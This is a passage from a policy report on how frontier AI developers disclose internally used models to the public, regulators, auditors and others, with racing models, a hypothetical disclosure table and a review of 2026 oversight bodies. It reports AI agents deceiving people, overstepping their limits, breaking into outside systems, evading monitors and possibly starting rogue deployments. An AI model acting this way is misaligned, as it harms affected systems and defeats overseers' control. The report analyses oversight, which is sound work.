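| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, each increase in information raises the danger. In the bottom row, making capabilities public lowers it from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, which occurs when both enmity and the importance of skill are low. Developers now know a good deal about their own abilities, so no disclosure policy can bring about the situation in the column where nobody knows anything, and the useful comparison is between the other two columns.

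The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1, and over 99% when *m* is 10. Public information can reveal that the states are far apart, so that they compete less, or that they are close, so that they cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless races are highly decisive, so public information is safer than private information in most cases. This nearly reverses the original warning.

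Frontier AI might be one of the exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But AI companies are probably not competing for a single prize that ends the race.

Disclosing a lead may increase risk, or it may slow rivals down. A state that learns it is far behind may not give up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, but Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that research as finding that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions research in which companies disclose progress to show strength or persuade cautious competitors to leave the race.

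There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

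Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the opponent's last move had the clearest influence. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

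The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe when both had just played Safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slightly higher chance of choosing Unsafe again.

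The experiment did not compare secrecy with openness, since all the players could respond to each other's moves. It suggests, though, that the content of a disclosure matters. News that a rival is cutting corners may encourage others to do the same, while evidence that it is being careful may have the opposite effect. The two racing models cover only what competitors know about capability, so they give some support for keeping exact test scores and computing figures from rivals, but not for hiding whether safeguards exist or how much of the work people review.

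### Five ways to reveal less detail

A developer can often publish a less precise version of a sensitive fact instead of leaving it out. For example, it could give a rough figure for the share of training changes that a human expert reviewed.

| Method | Example | What an outsider can still conclude | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | "50–75%" | The rough level | Movement within the range, such as a fall from 74% to 51% |
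| Threshold statement | "More than half" | Which side of the line the figure is on | How close it is to the line |
| Delay | The exact figure, six months late | How the company behaved, and whether its earlier claims were true | The chance to act in time |
| Aggregation | One average for all internal models | The overall level | Any model that differs greatly from the rest |
| Redaction with a stated reason | "Figure removed: commercially sensitive" | That the figure exists, and why the company says it withheld it | The figure, and any way to judge whether the reason is genuine |

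A threshold statement is much more useful if the regulator chooses the threshold. When a company chooses its own, a sceptical reader should assume that the company barely meets it, as Grossman's apple buyers would. If every company has to say whether it reviews more than half of all changes, readers can't infer anything from the choice of threshold, but they can compare the companies.

An average can hide what outsiders need to know. Suppose people review 95% of the changes that each of nine models makes, but only 15% of those made by a tenth model, which helps to train its successor. If all ten make the same number of changes, the average is a reassuring 87%. Averages can also reveal more than a company intended. If it publishes an average of 60% for three models that make equal numbers of changes, and later gives 80% and 70% for two of them, anyone can work out that the third is at 30%.

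Delayed disclosure suits research strategy, which loses value as rivals catch up. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for information about which family an internal model belongs to. Delay works badly for information about safeguards. Internal models often change quickly through short-lived variants, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so a figure published six months late might describe a model the company no longer uses.

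Readers learn more from a redacted report when someone who has read the full text says how important the redactions are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still don't learn the missing facts, but they know METR thought those facts would not change the result. Delaney and colleagues similarly ask developers to explain why any evidence they omit would be uninformative. Without that explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a test that nobody ran.

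### One deployment, three reports

Suppose a company called Larch starts using a model called Larch-5 on 3 March. Ninety days later, on 1 June, it produces a public report, a confidential one for the regulator and a more detailed one for an auditor. Every fact that differs from the version to its left is in bold.

| Fact | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Larch-5, in use since 3 March | Same | Same |
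| Main uses | Coding, designing experiments, generating training data | Same | Same |
| Training changes that a human expert reviewed | 62%, down from 81% last quarter | Same | Same |
| Share of internal inference | More than half | **71%** | **Weekly figures, from 58% to 84%** |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors check all the model's work | **Monitors caught 83% of 200 planted sabotage attempts** | **Monitors caught 144 of 150 attempts in code and 22 of 50 in training data** |
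| Biology test | Higher score than Larch's best public model | **74%, compared with 61% for the public model** | **Both scores, with all questions and answers** |
| Incidents | One, with no effect outside the company | **The model used a password outside its task on 9 April; staff noticed on 12 April** | **Full logs, including the flaw that exposed the password** |
| Access to the version without filters | A restricted group | **38 people** | **Their roles and access records** |
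| Protection against insiders | Withheld because details could help a malicious insider | **Summary of staff vetting; two security violations** | **Vetting rules and anonymised case files** |

The public learns that human review fell by 19 percentage points in the quarter Larch began using a stronger model. Journalists and legislators can ask why, but they can't tell whether the monitors make up for the missing human review.

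The auditor's version shows that the monitors missed 28 of the 50 attempts to sabotage training data, and such sabotage is one way for a fault in Larch-5 to reach its successor. The 83% average looks fairly good and might reassure the regulator, but it hides this weakness, which is the most serious. The regulator should therefore ask for results by type of sabotage.

Publishing the breakdown would show an attacker which kinds of work are monitored least reliably. But the public sentence about monitoring, while true, makes the monitoring seem far better than it is. Larch could add that its monitors are much less reliable for some kinds of work than for others, without naming them. An honest auditor could not sign a statement like METR's about this report, because the missing facts matter to the conclusion.

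### Cheap facts and contested ones

The top three rows of the Larch table are the same in every version because revealing those facts does little harm. Hundreds of employees may know that a model exists, so keeping it secret gives little protection against a determined spy or thief. A broad list of uses rarely reveals anything surprising. An attacker who knows the share of changes that people review can tell that some pass without human review, but not which ones.

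But that share is easy to inflate. An engineer who glances at 500 lines of code before approving them has reviewed them in a sense, and a company could review hundreds of trivial changes while skipping the few that matter. Charnock and colleagues are therefore right to ask about the method as well as the percentage. They also suggest that developers could one day count the defects reviewers find, but would probably share the counts only with regulators because the counts could expose gaps in oversight.

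Computing share is more contested, because a sudden rise could reveal a company's priorities and spur its rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised or high-level figure or, if publication might intensify a race, giving the figure only to regulators and other third parties under confidentiality agreements. Their measure needs a clearer definition. It compares internally deployed models with other models, and in one place with "public models", but under their definition a model can be both internally deployed and public. A regulator should specify whether it wants the share that goes to unreleased models or to all models doing privileged work. OpenAI has already announced a hundredfold increase in the share of computing it devotes to writing internal code, so it would struggle to argue that a rough range is too dangerous to publish.

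The two proposals disagree about how to report one detail of safeguards, the number of people with access to internal models. Charnock and colleagues include an approximate number in their disclosure list, although they would let companies keep sensitive access details out of public reports. Delaney and colleagues put these counts in the confidential annex on insiders. A rounded total seems harmless, but a count for each level of access is more sensitive, because a spy who learns that only four people can copy the weights has a much shorter list of targets.

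Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are the hardest to classify as public or secret. They help the public judge how much is at stake, and developers often publish them for models they release. But if an unreleased model has an exceptional score, thieves could learn from it that the model is worth stealing, and rivals could learn how far behind they are. Delaney and colleagues put biological, chemical and cybersecurity scores mainly in the confidential annex, where the regulator can compare them with the scores of public models. The exact score can be published later, but the public should at least learn whether an internal model has crossed a danger threshold that the developer set in advance. Crossing it may mean that the company needs stronger safeguards while staff are already using the model.

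## Who can receive confidential information and act on it?

A good recipient of confidential information should be able to compel a developer to hand it over, understand it, keep it secret, act on it, and tell the public something useful. Nobody outside the companies can yet do all five. The EU's AI Office formally comes closest, but its power over purely internal models is disputed. Government testers in the United States and Britain understand the models better than most outsiders, but they get access only if developers agree. The most promising arrangement is probably to pair a body that has legal powers with one that has technical skill.

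| Recipient | Compel? | Understand? | Keep secret? | Act? | Tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testers (CAISI) | No | Yes, on a small budget | Probably | By advising others | It could, but had stopped publishing by November 2026 |
| UK AISI | No | Yes | Probably | By advising others | Yes, and it often does |
| White House AI task force | Claims to, with no stated penalty | With other agencies' help | Probably | Through the agencies its leaders run | Yes |
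| EU AI Office and US state offices | EU: yes, where the AI Act applies; states: mostly summaries | Probably less than the testers | Yes, by law | Fines, or court cases seeking them | A little |
| Committees of Congress | Yes, by subpoena | With expert help | Unreliably | Hearings and new laws | Yes |
| Rival developers, through the Frontier Model Forum | No | Very well | From the public, but they are competitors | In their own systems | General findings |
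| Investors | No, though their regulator can | Finances better than AI | No | Sell shares or sue | Company filings are public |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Only through contracts | Computing volume, seldom its purpose | Usually, by contract | Could cut off supply | Rarely |
| Foreign governments | Not through an incident channel | Varies | Doubtful | Protect their own systems | Unlikely |

### American government testers

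The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies.

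Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. That makes the tests more relevant to internal deployment, where staff often use such versions. But the agreements focus on testing before public release, so there may be no obvious time to test a model that a company never plans to release. The count of 40 assessments also doesn't show how many internal models CAISI never saw.

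CAISI has no permanent legal standing. A company can stop cooperating, and an administration can reshape the centre at will. In April, the current administration pushed out a director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

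Two anonymous former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. The government would then be better placed to act on CAISI's findings, but the public would have less reason to trust them.

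Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models tested got about half the questions right, and the best about 67%. Even when models recognised that an answer could help someone do harm, they usually gave it. Scale has good reason to keep the questions private, since models could otherwise learn them in training, but that reason doesn't justify withholding results.

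Companies may also hesitate to confide in a government that is both a customer and an opponent. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position might reasonably worry that officials would use evidence about its strongest internal model for purposes other than safety. A law restricting how the government could use such evidence would make disclosure easier for companies to accept.

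### From voluntary tests to a demand for incident reports

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using the scheme to impose compulsory licences or approvals.

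The administration finished its voluntary scheme for testing AI models in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers hacking abilities. Officials had still not published the scheme by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell what a developer had agreed to or what a model had to do to pass.

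The government became stricter about incidents in October. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying this was "not optional".

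The demand is broader than the state laws in one useful respect, since it covers ordinary break-ins and frauds as well as catastrophes. The Force told Anthropic to inform the public and the organisations affected. But its statement named no law that requires compliance and no penalty for ignoring the demand. The Force has some indirect leverage because one of its co-chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission. CNA notes that the commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI or conceals known weaknesses.

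An incident rule also leaves out most internal use, because a developer can run a powerful model for months without an incident to report. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September deals with internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These steps may improve oversight inside the companies, but they don't commit the companies to telling the government which models staff are using.

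A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release or after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The NSA is experienced at keeping secrets, but the public might learn very little from its reviews.

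Representative Lori Trahan's proposed changes to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, are more relevant to internal deployment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the changes would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Committees can subpoena documents without either bill. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda. Committees are well placed to find out why a company delayed a report, but they are a poor place to keep the details of a safeguard flaw that hasn't been fixed.

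### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, but no more power to demand access to a model. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee by letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

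Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to ITPro before it published.

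The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is confirmed, but the reports of an American request come from unnamed officials. It is not established that the companies agreed to the request, or that a similar one explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. The claim of a standing policy is plausible, because the June order also envisaged giving the US government access before other partners. The claim is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release, unless American testers had already finished.

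Testing second would matter less if the first tester published its results. The public learned from UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. If CAISI tests a model first and publishes nothing, and UK AISI has to wait until release, the public may get no independent government assessment while there is still time to delay the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

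Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and new abilities that could cause serious harm. Outsiders get general reports on good practice, which don't identify which company had a problem or show whether it fixed it.

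An industry alert is a sensible way to spread an urgent technical warning, because other developers know what to do with it. By late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed test models reaching the open internet. An alert then might have led Anthropic to find its own models' break-ins two months earlier than it did. The timing of Anthropic's discovery suggests that it received no such warning, or at least none that it acted on.

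The Forum is less suitable for test scores and plans for internal research. Its members are the competitors a company most wants to keep these secret from, and they might hurry if they learned of a rival's progress. They also share an interest in avoiding expensive regulation, so a private exchange between them can't replace a report to a government.

### What do investors learn?

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to the value of those shares. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a 335-page prospectus, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and devoted 93 of those pages to risks. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could increase "the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", according to Boston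 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The filing also covers internal use, in general terms. Anthropic said that using its own models to build new ones could reproduce flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts independently. Investors can learn from these warnings that a type of risk exists, but the warnings are much less useful for judging a particular model, because they could apply equally well to one with excellent safeguards and one with hardly any.

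Securities law discourages some evasions. In a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. But the law mainly requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its likely effect on the company.

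That test can miss a large danger to the public, because an investor could reasonably ignore a risk that a regulator would consider urgent. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and one of its internal deployments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage this year. The expected damage to the public is $2 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $100 million, or 0.01% of the company's value.

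Small incidents can go unreported because they cost little relative to a company's revenue. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a break-in that cost it $2 million to fix would amount to about 0.01% of that. The incident might still be important evidence that a model had learned to get around its controls. The SEC's four-day reporting rule also defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems and data, so a developer whose AI broke into someone else's computers might have nothing to report.

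Investors may not want to restrain internal use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Shareholders could therefore welcome news that internal models were doing more of the research. He also notes that the founders will largely keep control through a special share, so ordinary shareholders can do little except sell or sue.

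### Employees as a source

Employees can reveal a deployment that their company has told nobody about, but the law protects them only if they report certain kinds of problems to certain people.

California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect employees who go to a journalist. To be protected, staff need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

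The state's general whistleblower law, which covers other staff, is mainly about violations of law. This is a serious limitation because using a worrying model internally is often legal. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks the monitoring is inadequate may have no violation to report.

Federal securities law also protects employees from retaliation if they tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, and they may receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. This option became more useful at Anthropic when its shares began trading in November, because staff can now compare the company's regular statements to investors with what they see at work. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. European rules also protect some disclosures to the public, for example when the danger is imminent.

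An insider can often show that a model exists, when staff began using it, or that a manager received a warning, but will find it much harder to show how common a problem is across the company. Someone on the coding team may never see the biology tests, and a leaked message about a broken monitor doesn't show whether another team fixed it the next day. Copying logs to fill the gaps could expose trade secrets and put the insider at legal risk.

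The most valuable thing an insider can give a regulator may therefore be the name of a document or a model. A regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, which is the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe. An employee can solve that with one sentence, and the regulator can then use its own powers to get the full record.

Staff can also influence policy without revealing anything confidential. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. Several alarming incidents also happened around that time, so it is hard to know how much the resignation contributed.

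### Cloud and chip suppliers

A developer can hide a model from the public more easily than it can hide large computing purchases from its supplier. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times.

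The supplier knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can measure the chips' electricity use and network traffic. It usually can't see what the customer asks the models to do, but it can infer a little from usage patterns. A training run may keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while demand from the customer's users tends to rise and fall with the working day. However, internal agents can work all night, and running them looks much like serving users in another time zone.

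These records would be most useful for checking what a developer reports. If suppliers' records showed 100,000 chips in use but the developer's report to a regulator accounted for only 70,000, the regulator could ask about the other 30,000. This check would work less well for a company such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, because no outside cloud company sees the total.

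Suppliers are also among the few outsiders who might notice a closed deployment at a large customer. If a bank runs a private model on rented chips, the cloud company at least knows how large the installation is, but if the bank installs its own chips in its own building, the seller may know only that it made the sale.

Governments have begun to ask more of suppliers, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips are. A system for checking location could later help regulators build a more complete inventory of computing power, although a chip's location reveals little about how it is used.

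Suppliers aren't neutral, though. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, while Amazon is an Anthropic investor. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. According to The New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the transfer, a supplier has little incentive to report a customer that spends billions of dollars. A legal duty to report total computing use would be more reliable than voluntary reporting.

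### Channels between states

An AI agent can break into a computer in another country within seconds, and the victim may mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which could reduce that danger. The announcement isn't evidence that either side has since passed on a useful warning, and officials could use the channel without the public knowing.

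A secure channel between governments is useful only if each side trusts it enough to answer, and earlier crises give some reason for caution. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.

A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of the Australian Medicare portal, a direct line between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have helped until OpenAI discovered the break-in and told American officials. The White House's demand for immediate reports might therefore make such a line more useful than any improvement to the line would.

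Both governments will be reluctant to reveal much about their companies' strongest models, as the reported American request concerning Britain, a close ally, suggests. But an initial warning could let the victim start repairs without revealing what else the model can do. It could list the affected computers, the time of the intrusion, whether the activity had stopped, and the name of an engineer to call.

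## Can outside auditors look inside and still report freely?

Outside auditors can now get extensive internal access at some frontier developers and publish conclusions the companies may not like, but they are much less free to publish the evidence. In 2026 the developers also chose their auditors and set the limits of each investigation, so even an auditor with full control of its text had reasons to be careful.

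An audit can cover what a test of a single model misses, such as the permissions, monitoring and management decisions behind internal use. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the arrangements in 2026 were all voluntary.

### One assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report and released it on 19 May.

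The main question was whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

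METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. METR had more independence than in its earlier work, but it acknowledges that it still made concessions. It told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions, and it let companies remove some interesting supporting details without noting the removal. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good working relationships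 influenced these choices.

Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left because it disliked what it read, so the four that finished may make the industry look better than it is. Avoiding comparisons can also let a company with weak monitoring share the reputation of three others with better monitoring.

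METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. This approach also suits models that never go on sale. But the report appeared 64 days after the assessment period ended, and staff may have been using newer models by then.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic described a system with three levels of access, which CNA reported the same day.

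| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More non-public information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier | Six METR staff |

The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, according to its announcement as quoted by the news site Infobae. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

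METR had less freedom as recently as September, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Withholding architectural details could cause problems, because METR relied partly on such information in the Frontier Risk Report to conclude that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That conclusion was an important reason to think that monitoring the written reasoning would work. METR would need to know if a later design allowed long hidden reasoning. Anthropic could tell METR this without revealing the rest of the design, but METR might have to accept the answer without verifying it.

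Anthropic named four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. First-tier evaluators don't have that freedom to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

The agreement also bars the six from sharing confidential information with the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means most of METR's researchers can't check their colleagues' reasoning against the evidence.

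### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the announcement, according to METR's *Updates*. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment, and the second, on 5 November, was the study of automated research that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Neither review clearly came from the embedded arrangement. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the November study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

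The November study is still the best available evidence of what Anthropic lets an outsider publish. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The missing evidence bears on a promise Anthropic has made. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that the company has set a threshold, which is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. In August, the company said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold and invited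 METR to examine that claim.

METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace, just short of the threshold. If AI caused all of the increase, Anthropic would be at the threshold. Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold could therefore depend on the 80% figure, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

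McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone. Anthropic could let a second outside group or a government tester read the full version and say whether it agrees with METR about the 80% figure.

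The study's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace also gives some reassurance about METR's independence, because the company might not have chosen to publicise it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

### The dispute over editorial control

On 5 October, ten days before Anthropic's announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the account in The Indian Express, adds that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

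Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text. Reuters's sources are anonymous, but it also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

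The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns one developer's methods might later work at another. METR lists some precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), including restrictions on which models each researcher can see. It has also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

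Some of the proposed remedies would weaken the audits. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators, which could make staff less willing to speak frankly. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this would leave some companies without one. It would also make it harder to notice when one company's safeguards fall behind another's.

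METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran into more practical problems when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had noticed gaps. The investigators edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators in future had affected what they wrote and redacted.

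### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety employees who had done so. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

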